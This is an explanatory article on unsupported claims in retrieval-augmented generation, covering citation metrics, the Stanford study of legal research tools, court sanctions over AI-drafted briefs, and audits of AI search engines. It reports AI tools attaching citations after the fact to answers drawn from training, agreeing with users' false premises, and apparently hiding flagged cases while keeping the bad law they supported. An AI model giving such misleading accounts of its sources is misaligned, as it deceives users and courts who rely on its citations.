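# Unsupported claims in retrieval-augmented generation

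## How does a retrieval-augmented system work, and when is a claim unsupported?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method for answering questions in which a search step fetches documents and a language model writes an answer with those documents in its input. A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, following probabilities learned from a large body of training text. RAG underlies the AI summaries at the top of web search results, legal research assistants and many tools for querying an organisation's own files. The answers usually carry citations, but they often contain unsupported claims, which are statements that the retrieved documents neither state nor imply, whether or not they are true.

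*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) introduced the name and the basic design. Language models of the time held facts only in their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers could not easily update those facts or trace an answer to its source. Lewis and colleagues therefore attached a searchable copy of Wikipedia to a model with 400 million parameters.

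### From documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, the operator splits the documents into passages, because a whole document is usually too long and covers too many subjects to match against one question. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages. Splitting text at a fixed length can separate a sentence from the condition that qualifies it.

A program called an encoder then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts on related matters get similar lists. The question goes through an encoder too. The retriever, the part of the system that selects what the model will see, scores each passage by comparing the two vectors. In the 2020 design the probability of choosing passage z for question x is

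p(z | x) ∝ exp( d(z) · q(x) )

where d(z) is the passage's vector, q(x) is the question's, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Only the highest-scoring passages go forward, five or ten of them during training. The encoders had learned from questions paired with passages that contained the answers, but the score is still a measure of likeness. It carries no information about whether a passage is true.

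Current systems rank search results in several stages. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, describe one built for TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Two search models, one matching weighted words and the other comparing vectors, each fetched 1,000 candidates. The organisers merged the two lists, used a language model to reorder them, and kept the top 100 candidates.

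The system next puts the question and the top passages in the context, which is all the text the model receives for one answer. The model then generates the answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on the context and the words already written.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways that systems add citations. Some systems write the answer from training alone, then search for pages that agree with it. Others retrieve first, write an uncited answer, and run a separate search for sources at the end. Still others have the model write citations as it goes. Entrants in the TREC track had to submit answers in that form, with at most 400 words and each sentence linked to the passages said to support it. A citation that the model writes is generated text like the rest of the answer, and unless the builder adds a check,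 no step compares the sentence with the cited passage.

The newest systems repeat the cycle of retrieval and generation. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) review "agentic" RAG in *SoK* and describe designs in which the model's output determines when to search, what to search for and when to stop.

### Why people expected retrieval to end invention

Researchers often compare using a model with only its training to a closed-book exam, and using RAG to an open-book one. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of legal research software, gives the example of asking for the year *Brown v. Board of Education* was decided. Training may be enough for a case this famous. For an obscure case, a closed-book model can invent a realistic year, whereas a RAG system looks up the case and puts the date in the context. Vendors have made strong claims on this basis. For example,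 in February 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG, in the company's Westlaw research tool, "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

Early results were encouraging. Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 44.5% of a standard set of questions, compared with 34.5% for a much larger closed-book model. They also tested the system with copies of Wikipedia from 2016 and 2018, asking about 82 world leaders who had changed between those dates. The system named about 70% of the leaders correctly when the copy matched the year in question, but only 12% or 4% when it didn't, depending on the direction of the mismatch, so most of its answers depended on the retrieved text.

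Lewis and colleagues claimed only that their system hallucinated less, and two of their own observations show why it did not stop hallucinating. First, when no retrieved passage contained the answer, the system still answered 11.8% of questions correctly. They count this as an advantage over software that can only copy out text, which it is for a quiz, but for a reader who needs answers to rest on the documents, each of those answers is a true but unsupported claim. Second, when the system wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, the retrieved documents strongly influenced the start of a novel's title but had much less influence after the first word. The model could finish "The Sun Also Rises" from its training.

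The arithmetic of generation makes this unsurprising. At each step the model computes

p( yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁ )

the probability of the next piece yᵢ given the question, the passage and the answer so far. The passage is one input to a calculation that the trained parameters carry out. Nothing in the formula sets the probability of an unsupported word to zero. *EvidentialRAG* (2026), a paper on conflicting sources, lists the consequences: with the right evidence in the context, a model may still ignore it, distort it or overgeneralise from it.

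### Truth, support and citation

A claim in a cited answer may be false, unsupported by the retrieved documents, or unsupported by the particular document cited. These are separate failures, but in everyday use people often call all of them "hallucination".

The most useful test for support comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google Research. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), they call a statement s attributable to a source P if an ordinary reader would affirm "According to P, s". In their example, a paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The claim that he was 25 when the album came out passes the test because a reader can work out his age from the dates, even though the paragraph never states it. The sentence "he was 25 years old" cannot be tested until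 the person and time are specified. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave truth and source quality to other measures.

Citation is a narrower matter. Suppose an answer names Berlin as the capital of Germany, and the system has retrieved one page that states this and another about Berlin's nightlife. In this example from Wallat and colleagues, citing the nightlife page leaves the answer true and supported, but with a citation that does not hold up. This is a misattributed claim, a claim credited to a real source that does not support it. (The legal study's word for it is "misgrounded".)

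A claim can also be false even when its source fully supports it. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Miami Herald, describes a blog post in which the BBC podcast host Thomas Germain claimed to have won a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place. A day later, Google's AI summary repeated his victory as fact. The article also gives an example of the reverse, in which the summary said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into a hall of fame but linked to the hall's website, which listed him.

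| Is the claim true? | Do the retrieved documents support it? | Does the cited document support it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Berlin is the capital, citing the page that states it |
| Yes | Yes | No | Berlin is the capital, citing the nightlife page |
| Yes | No | No citation | A correct answer from training that no retrieved passage contains |
| Yes | No | Yes | An answer from training, with a source that a later search found |
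| No | Yes | Yes | The hot-dog champion, citing the invented blog post |
| No | No | No | No record of Yo-Yo Ma, citing the page that lists him |

An answer can be correct and still include claims that its cited sources don't support. Webb (2026) reports in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* that Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, put short factual questions to Google and examined 1,609 of the resulting AI Overviews. About 91% gave the correct answer. Only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their cited sources, while 52% were correct but included at least one unsupported claim.

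In those figures, "correct" refers only to the answer to the question asked, whereas the support check covers the whole overview. An automated grader, a model that judges whether a source supports a claim, did the checking, and Oumi verified only a small sample by hand. Oumi could not see what Google's model had received and assumed it was the quoted page fragments, titles and addresses. A claim that failed the check may therefore still have had support in text that Google retrieved but did not display. Google objected that the test questions do not reflect what people search for.

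A model may produce "Berlin" from training and then attach a page that happens to agree. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation, and in their experiment it accounted for up to 57% of citations. The reader sees the same sentence and working link as when the model takes its answer from the page. This matters because a system that habitually answers from training and finds a source afterwards will do the same when what it learned in training is wrong.

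### A bridge closure in five sentences

An invented case brings the kinds of fault together. A system retrieves three short reports:

- **Report A** (county highways office, Monday): "Harrow Bridge closed to vehicles at 05:30 today after inspectors found a crack in a girder. Pedestrians may still cross."
- **Report B** (local newspaper, Monday): "Two haulage firms in Millbrook expect the closure to add about 40 minutes to each trip. The county engineer expects repairs to take at least three weeks."
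- **Report C** (police, Tuesday): "Harrow Bridge remains closed to vehicles. Officers turned back eleven cars overnight."

It then produces this summary:

| Sentence | Cites | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The bridge closed to vehicles on Monday after inspectors found a crack in a girder. | A | Supported | Report A states all of it |
| 2. Pedestrians cannot cross either. | A | Contradicted | Report A states that they can |
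| 3. Overloaded lorries caused the crack. | A | Added | No report gives a cause |
| 4. Haulage firms across the county expect about 40 minutes' delay on each trip. | B | Over-generalised | Report B covers two firms in one town |
| 5. The county engineer expects repairs to take at least three weeks. | C | Misattributed | The estimate is in Report B |

Sentences 2, 3 and 4 are strictly also misattributed, because they cite reports that do not support them, but the table uses that label only for sentence 5, where the citation is the only fault. The error in sentence 4 is probably the easiest to miss, because the figure and source are correct and only the subject is too broad. Sentence 3 would be unsupported even if overloaded lorries did cause the crack. If the inspectors mistook a surface mark for a crack, sentence 1 is partly false but still supported.

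Different checking schemes would score this summary differently. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares each claim with everything retrieved and labels it entailed, contradicted or baseless. Sentence 5 passes under this scheme because Report B is in the context, and three of the five sentences fail. The TREC evaluations compare each sentence with its cited passage alone. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) defines the grades as full support, partial support (the passage contains only some of the information) and no support. Sentence 5 fails this test, so four of the five sentences fail, though a judge might well give sentence 4 partial support. The same summary can therefore have a failure rate of 60% or 80%, even when both schemes are applied correctly.

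### Counting claims and counting answers

The unit being counted matters as much as the test for support. A claim-level rate is the share of claims that are unsupported, while a response-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one unsupported claim. Sentences are an awkward unit in between, because one sentence can hold several claims. Yu and colleagues break a one-sentence answer about a free software trial into five claims, of which the documents support two, contradict two and do not mention the last. The claim-level rate for that answer is 60%, but the response-level rate is 100% because it contains at least one unsupported claim.

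If each claim has probability p of being unsupported, and the claims in an answer are independent of one another, an answer with n claims contains at least one unsupported claim with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being unsupported, the chance that a 20-claim answer contains at least one unsupported claim is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. That chance is 10% for a five-claim answer and 87% for a 100-claim report. For 95% of 20-claim answers to contain no unsupported claims, the claim-level rate would have to be about 0.26%, or one claim in 390.

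Real errors are not independent. A single misread passage can cause errors in several sentences, and some questions are harder throughout than others. Errors are linked more directly in systems that search repeatedly. Mishra and colleagues describe how such a system adds each intermediate conclusion to its working memory and conditions later steps on it, so an early unsupported claim becomes part of the basis for later ones. When errors cluster, fewer answers are affected than the formula predicts, but each affected answer contains more errors on average. For 20-claim answers with a 2% claim-level rate, the response-level rate could be anywhere from 2%, if every claim in an affected answer is unsupported, to 40%, if no answer contains more than one error.

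In Oumi's data, overviews averaged three claims each, and 33% of the claims were unsupported. If each claim's chance of being unsupported were independent of the others, about 70% of overviews would contain at least one unsupported claim. The observed share was lower, between 52% and 61%, depending on how many of the factually incorrect overviews also had an unsupported claim. Clustering of unsupported claims in the same overviews would account for the gap, although differences in length between overviews would also produce some of it.

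The error rate per claim and the share of responses containing an error can also improve by different amounts. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-5.4* that the model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, while its full responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error. This can happen with long answers, because an answer with three errors still contains errors after one is removed. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the response measure improved more. The chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that incorrect claims fell by about two-thirds, from 12.7% for the older o3 model to 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking. Responses with at least one major incorrect claim fell by more than three-quarters, from 22.0% to 4.8%, but this measure includes only major errors, so the two do not count quite the same errors.

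OpenAI still reported figures in both units in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), where a grading model with web access checked for factual errors. All these OpenAI figures measure whether claims are true, so a response could pass even if all its links pointed to the wrong page.

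## How often do commercial legal research tools make unsupported claims?

When a lawyer cites a case, the judge and the other side will look it up, so a true statement of the law is not enough. Companies that sell legal databases therefore advertised their first AI research tools on the reliability of their citations, and Magesh and colleagues collected their claims. LexisNexis offered "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" from its assistant, Lexis+ AI. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, wrote that its CoCounsel assistant "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters, which also owns the Westlaw database, wrote that it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content and building in checks.

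LexisNexis's promise was true only in a narrow sense. Jeff Pfeifer, a chief product officer at the company, told Legal Dive that "linked" meant a user could review the reference through a hyperlink. But a link can open a real case unrelated to the sentence it follows. Magesh and colleagues point out that, by this standard, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would be free of hallucinations. They also mention a 2024 report of Lexis+ AI citing cases from 2025, so some citations may have failed even the narrow test. At Thomson Reuters, one executive appeared to use "hallucination" only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another used it for plausible answers that are "completely false". Misreporting the ruling in a real case might not count as a hallucination under either definition.

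### How the Stanford study tested the tools

The researchers, from Stanford and Yale, tested three RAG products in spring 2024 and published the final paper in 2025. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research search large collections of court decisions, statutes and regulations. Westlaw's tool appeared to run on OpenAI's GPT-4. Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, searches only a library of about 90,000 guides and other resources that the company's own lawyers maintain. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4 without retrieval.

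The researchers used 202 questions. They wrote or adapted 162 of them and took the other 40 from a bar exam course and an existing legal benchmark. Many of the questions concern a "circuit", one of the regions of the US federal appeals system. A ruling by one circuit's court does not bind the others, so the right answer can depend on where the client lives.

| Group | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
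| General legal research | 80 | What are the four fair use factors? |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Can a private litigant in the Eighth Circuit sue under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act? |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case showing that absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels is theft |
| Factual recall | 30 | What year did the court decide *Riley v. Albany Savings Bank*? |

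The researchers registered the questions publicly on 22 March 2024. With one exception, they had not run any of them beforehand, so they could not pick questions they knew the tools would fail. They pasted each question by hand into a new conversation and finished testing Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4 by 22 April. They tested Westlaw's tool in late May, because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access and granted it only after the first version of the study appeared.

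People with legal training graded every answer for correctness. An answer with any false information was incorrect. If an answer was correct, they also checked its citations. An answer that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right, misgrounded if it cites the unrelated *Miranda v. Arizona*, and ungrounded if it cites nothing. The study then sorts answers into three outcomes:

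- **Accurate:** correct and grounded.
- **Incomplete:** a refusal, or a correct answer without citations for its key points.
- **Hallucinated:** incorrect or misgrounded.

To test the grading, a fourth person graded a random sample of 48 answers without seeing the first grades. The two sets of grades agreed on 85.4% of the sample, or 41 answers. Some agreement would occur by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

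κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The study's graders had a kappa of 0.77, which is good agreement for legal work of this kind. It implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 37% of the answers. The graders still disagreed on about one answer in seven, so a difference of two or three percentage points between tools means little.

The study's definition of hallucination differs from a lack of support in the retrieved documents. A tool can repeat a retrieved document faithfully and still hallucinate if a later decision has overruled that document or if it applies to another jurisdiction. A true statement that the model took from its training counts as incomplete rather than as a hallucination if it has no citation, even when no retrieved document supports it. The study's response-level rates are therefore a good measure of how often a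 lawyer would have received a misleading answer, but a rougher guide to how often the tools made claims that their retrieved documents didn't support.

### What the study found

Lexis+ AI performed best, answering 65% of the questions accurately. The last two columns of the table help explain the differences between the tools.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers | Average length in words |
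|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 33% | about 45% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17% | about 47% | 175 |

The percentages do not all add up to 100 because of rounding and small revisions to the grades. The average lengths exclude refusals.

Without access to documents, GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to the study's chart as reproduced in LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). All three legal tools hallucinated less often, but much of the two Thomson Reuters tools' advantage came from answering fewer questions. Ask Practical Law AI has the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI in the table, but it gave a complete answer to fewer than 40% of the questions. Its library contains articles about legal practice, not the law itself, so it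 often had nothing relevant to retrieve. Almost half of its complete answers were wrong or misgrounded.

The hallucination rate among complete answers is the number of hallucinated answers divided by the number of hallucinated and accurate answers combined. For GPT-4 it is at least 43%, the rate among all its answers, because excluding incomplete answers can only raise it. Magesh and colleagues conclude that complete answers from the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* reported that in the study's first version, Ask Practical Law AI's complete answers were about as unreliable as GPT-4's and more than twice as unreliable as Lexis+ AI's.

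The comparison with GPT-4 is slightly uneven. The researchers told GPT-4 to cite cases and to avoid hedging unless absolutely necessary, so that its answers would resemble those of the legal tools. The instruction against hedging discourages refusals, so GPT-4 might otherwise have declined to answer some of the questions it got wrong.

Westlaw's answers were also 60% longer than those of Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to contain an error. If errors are independent and equally common per word, the 21% rate for complete Lexis+ AI answers at 219 words would become

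1 − (1 − 0.21)^(350/219) ≈ 0.31

or about 31% at Westlaw's average length. Westlaw's actual share was about 45%, so length on these assumptions accounts for less than half of the gap. It does nothing to excuse Ask Practical Law AI, which wrote the shortest answers of the three. From a lawyer's point of view the adjustment is also beside the point, since a long answer with one false statement still contains a false statement, and takes longer to check.

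Hallucination rates were high for general research questions, including bar exam questions, and slightly higher for questions about a particular place or time. The tools were most accurate on questions with a false premise. For example, when asked for a case showing that negligent government action can violate due process rights, Lexis+ AI replied that only intentional action can, and cited cases for this. The grading was more generous for these questions, because a refusal also counted as correct if it mentioned that the search had found no relevant sources.

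### Where the failures came from

Each tool displayed the list of documents that it had retrieved, though not the exact passages that went to the model. By comparing these documents with the answers, the researchers could work out likely reasons for each failure. They sorted the reasons into four types:

- **Naive retrieval:** the search missed the most relevant sources. A question about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, led Lexis+ AI to a source on "moral turpitude", an unrelated term.
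- **Inapplicable authority:** the answer relied on a document that does not govern the question. Lexis+ AI answered a question about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule with a case about deadlines in tax court.
- **Reasoning error:** the model misread or misapplied the text it had.
- **Sycophancy:** the answer went along with a user's mistaken assumption.

For each tool, the next table shows the percentage of hallucinated answers that each cause contributed to. An answer can have more than one cause, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

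| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Sycophancy | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Naive retrieval contributed to a much smaller share of failures for Westlaw (20%) than for Lexis+ AI, but Westlaw had about twice as many failures. Multiplying each share by the tool's hallucination rate shows that naive retrieval affected about 8% of all questions for Lexis+ AI and 7% for Westlaw. Inapplicable authority affected 6% and 8%, respectively. The tools differed most in reasoning errors, which affected about 5% of all questions for Lexis+ AI and 20% for Westlaw.

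The two tools had trouble finding the right law about equally often, and most of the difference between them arose after the search. While grading, the researchers noticed that Westlaw's search results often seemed relevant and helpful, but the model did not always reason through them correctly. They were judging closed systems from the outside, based on a few dozen failures per tool, but their findings suggest that a model can misreport the law even when it has the right documents.

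### Four wrong answers in detail

When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI named *Luther v. Locke*, a real case from a federal court in Virginia. The opinion is about 900 words long, uses the word "judge" nine times and concerns a plaintiff named William Luther, which probably made its vector similar to that of the question. A retriever that ranks documents by similarity can return a best match even when no good match exists. The model then attributed the opinion to Wilgarten, although the next sentence of its answer described an appeal from a decision by a Judge Ellis. Judge Leonie Brinkema wrote the opinion. It was not notable either, because the court never formally published it and only one outside decision has cited it. The citation still met LexisNexis's definition of hallucination-free because its link worked.

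In another test, Ask Practical Law AI answered that the law in the Fifth Circuit can bar a person under a domestic violence restraining order from buying a gun, citing a Practical Law article on firearms regulation. The article mentions a federal ban on gun possession by people under such orders, but adds that the Fifth Circuit had found the ban unconstitutional in *United States v. Rahimi* (2023). The answer repeated the general rule but left out the exception, the only part about the Fifth Circuit. The Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit's decision in June 2024, after the test. That brought the law closer to the tool's answer, but the cited article still did not support it.

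Westlaw's tool made a smaller change to its source in an answer about the online game *Second Life*. It stated that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in the things they created. In the opinion, the court uses the phrase about intellectual property to describe an announcement by the defendant, Linden, which ran the game, and takes no position of its own. The claim's wording is so close to the source that a reader who skimmed the cited passage could easily take it as confirmation. The difference is decisive for a lawyer because, of the two, only a court's ruling can bind other courts.

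The tools also confused courts with one another. One Westlaw answer included the claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. The Nebraska decision did not mention the federal case. Lexis+ AI presented a California rule on car searches as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that overturned it.

Some of Westlaw's false statements had no citation. The researchers repeatedly found claims that relied on an overruled case the answer did not name. They suspect that the system wrote its text first and added citations afterwards, hiding any case with a red flag in KeyCite, Westlaw's service for tracking whether a decision is still good law. If so, this safeguard against bad citations removed the warning but left the bad law in the answer, and lawyers would have no citation to check for the statements most likely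 to be wrong.

### The companies' replies and the limits of the study

Thomson Reuters first objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product. In a statement that appeared in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), it said that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for researching statutes and decisions, and that Westlaw AI-Assisted Research was the right tool. The objection is fair regarding Ask Practical Law AI's many incomplete answers. But when the researchers gained access to Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, they found that its accuracy and hallucination rate were both about twice those of Ask Practical Law AI.

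Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, then replied on a Thomson Reuters site that the company's own tests had found an accuracy of about 90%. The tests used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the study's error rate was higher because it included types of question that customers rarely or never ask.

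Both results could be right if customers' questions are much easier than the study's. Magesh and colleagues say that they chose difficult questions and that their rates do not estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. A hard test is appropriate because they wanted to find out whether RAG had eliminated hallucinations, as the companies claimed. But unusual questions cannot be the whole explanation, because the tools also did badly on bar exam questions and on widely taught legal doctrines. Dahn's post does not include the company's questions or grading rules, so it is unclear whether the company counted correct answers with misleading citations as accurate.

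The choice of questions matters. LLRX reports that an earlier study, which shared an author with this one, found a hallucination rate of 58% for GPT-4 on a different and much larger set of legal questions. That is 15 percentage points higher than in the Stanford test, though the studies also used different versions of the model.

LexisNexis likewise told Legal Dive that its own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination. It also used the study in its marketing, advertising in *Stanford study finds Lexis+ AI provides accurate responses* that Lexis+ AI was more than three times as accurate as Ask Practical Law AI.

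The sample was only 202 questions, so chance alone could move a rate of 17% by about five points in either direction, and a rate of 33% by six or seven. The difference between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw is too large for chance to explain easily, but the rates for individual groups of questions are much less certain. In the false-premise group, one answer changes the rate by almost five points. The products were also changing during the study, and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the researchers finished testing the first.

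Dahn also argued that errors do limited harm if lawyers use the tool to speed up their research and not to replace it. He wrote that users can typically spot a wrong answer quickly by following its references and checking KeyCite. KeyCite would warn a lawyer that a later court had overruled a case, but it does not compare an answer with the text of an opinion. A lawyer would have to read the passage in *Bragg* closely to discover that the announcement came from the defendant. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) reports that the law firm Paul Weiss spent nearly a year and a half testing a legal AI product without developing firm metrics, because checking the output took so much work that any gain in efficiency was hard to measure.

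### What later tests add

In July 2025 the evaluation company Vals AI put 200 questions to three legal products from smaller companies (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT with web search. Large law firms supplied the questions and model answers. Practising lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI, and other lawyers and law librarians graded all the answers without knowing who or what wrote them. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) reports accuracy scores of 78% to 81% for the legal products and 80% for ChatGPT. Every AI product scored higher than the lawyers on all three criteria (accuracy, quality of sources, and presentation).

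These scores look much better than the 41% to 65% that the leading tools achieved in the Stanford test, but they measure something different. Graders awarded up to three points for accuracy, and an answer with minor errors could still earn two. The Stanford graders would have counted an answer with any factual error, however minor, as a hallucination. A tool could score 80% if 80% of its answers were flawless and the rest earned no points, or if only 40% were flawless and the other 60% each lost one point for a minor error. LLRX's conclusion that about one answer in five contains errors therefore doesn't follow from the scores.

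Vals AI's test provides even less information about support. Graders scored the sources separately, again out of three, and gave one point to an answer that mixed correct citations with others that did not support it. Misattributed claims count only towards this general score for the strength of the sources, so the results include no separate rate for them. The legal products scored six points higher than ChatGPT on average on this criterion, which suggests that a specialised database helps a tool find good authorities even when it does not make the answer more accurate. In one question about hospital forms, ChatGPT correctly named two states with laws in force but cited only an article on the subject, not the laws.

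ChatGPT sometimes reported that it could not find a particular judgment or law, then answered from its training anyway. Graders often gave these answers partial credit, which is reasonable in a test of legal knowledge, and the user at least receives a warning. But the answers still contain claims that no retrieved document supports, so a benchmark that rewards them does not measure which product stays closest to its documents.

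The tools scored 14 points lower on average when a question covered more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT showed no such drop. The tools could also mistake the subject of a question. One question asked about a "sponsor" selling through an unlicensed "broker" in California. The lawyers recognised the vocabulary of securities trading and received full marks. Some of the AI products treated it as a real estate question, and others missed the relevant provisions.

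Neither Westlaw nor Lexis appears in Vals AI's results. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* also noted that the market leaders were absent. Vals AI allows companies to withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. A test that companies can leave after seeing their scores will tend to make the field look better than it is. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is a customer.

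LLRX summarises a randomised trial by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues in which 127 law students completed legal tasks in late 2024 with Vincent AI (a RAG tool), with OpenAI's o1-preview and no retrieval, or with no AI. Students with Vincent AI produced hallucinations at roughly the same rate as students with no AI. Those with o1-preview wrote better analysis but introduced hallucinations. Both AI groups worked much faster than students without AI. This is the best evidence here that retrieval can help in practice, but it does not show Vincent AI's own error rate, because the students may have noticed and removed some of its mistakes before handing in their work.

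The products in the Stanford study are no longer current. *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (LLRX, 2026) notes that the study covers neither Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, nor Westlaw's CoCounsel, released in August 2025. The underlying models have also improved greatly since GPT-4. The 17% and 33% figures are therefore not reliable error rates for today's legal research tools, though better models alone don't establish that the problem has gone.

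### Errors that reached the courts

In the best-known early court case, a New York lawyer cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. A search would have shown that they did not exist. Legal research tools can make errors that are harder to find, because the cases they cite are usually real.

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in a federal court in California, two law firms filed a ten-page brief with nine incorrect citations. Mealey's (2025), in *Special Master Imposes $31,100 In Costs After Attorneys' AI Briefing Errors*, reports that the special master, a court-appointed official handling part of the case, struck out the brief and ordered the firms to pay costs. The errors began in an outline by one of the lawyers, who said in a declaration quoted by the ABA Journal that he had relied in part on AI features in CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini. The first two are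 legal research products and Gemini is a general assistant, and the declaration does not establish which of the three produced the false citations. Nobody checked the outline before it became a brief, even though the lawyer had access to a legal database.

The tool is known in *United States v. Farris* (2026), a federal criminal appeal in the Sixth Circuit. The defendant's lawyer, Steven Howe, filed briefs that his staff had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025 and therefore with the newer product. The cases in the briefs existed, but some of the quotations did not. In excerpts of the opinion reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the judges say they searched for the quoted words and found nothing similar in any relevant legal authority. They concluded that the quotations were not simply misattributed or miscopied.

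The briefs also misreported two of the court's own decisions on longer sentences for defendants who had played a leading role in a crime. According to Howe's main brief, the court had reversed the longer sentence in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld it. In *United States v. Anthony* the court did overturn the increase, but only because of how the trial court had counted the people involved, which had no bearing on Farris's appeal. The mistake about *Washington* resembles several in the Stanford study, where Westlaw's older tool reported the opposite of what a court had decided. One case cannot show how often the newer product makes such mistakes, and the staff may have altered the product's text before filing.

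Howe's citations would have met the standard LexisNexis set for its links in 2023, since each led to a real case. But the judges wrote, in a passage LLRX quotes, that citing real authorities "does not absolve him", because he had still given the court false quotations and misleading arguments. They also objected that he had left staff to supervise the AI's work when he or another lawyer should have done it. Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'* reports that the court removed Howe from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and sent its opinion to the circuit's chief judge to consider disciplinary proceedings.

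## How often do AI search and research assistants cite real sources for things they do not say?

Legal research tools search a library that one company maintains, while general AI assistants search the open web, where a story may appear on the site that first published it, on a site that copied it and in a blog post that garbled it. Researchers have audited these products since 2023. They typically ask an assistant a set of questions, open the pages it cites and check whether each page contains what the answer attributes to it.

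### How auditors score citations

Two measures recur in these audits, sometimes under other names. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, define them as follows:

- **Citation recall** is the share of statements that their own citations fully support.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that support the statement they follow.

Liu and colleagues require a citation for every sentence about the outside world, however obvious it is. A citation that supports only part of a sentence counts towards precision only if the sentence's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. If these citations never counted, a system would lose marks for combining two sources correctly.

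Suppose an assistant writes four sentences from the three Harrow Bridge reports:

| Sentence | Cites | Support from each citation | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The bridge closed to vehicles on Monday, and two haulage firms expect delays of about 40 minutes a trip. | A, B | A: partial. B: partial. Together: full | Yes |
| 2. Pedestrians may still cross. | A, C | A: full. C: none | Yes |
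| 3. The county engineer expects repairs to take at least three weeks. | C | C: none | No |
| 4. Police turned back eleven cars overnight. | Nothing | | No |

Citation recall = 2 supported sentences / 4 sentences = 50%

Citation precision = 3 supporting citations / 5 citations = 60%

The reports support all four sentences, so checking them against everything retrieved would reveal no errors. The scores are also sensitive to small changes. If the assistant had left out the citation to Report B in sentence 1, the citation to Report A would no longer count, and both measures would drop to 25%.

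Neither measure is very informative on its own. An assistant could raise its recall by attaching every page it found to every sentence, but this would lower its precision. It could also reach 100% precision with one accurate citation in a long, otherwise uncited answer.

### Search engines and medical answers

Liu and colleagues audited four AI search engines in February and March 2023. They put 1,450 queries to each, including old Google searches, new questions from Reddit, and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Paid annotators judged the citations and rated how helpful each answer seemed on a scale of one to five.

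| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

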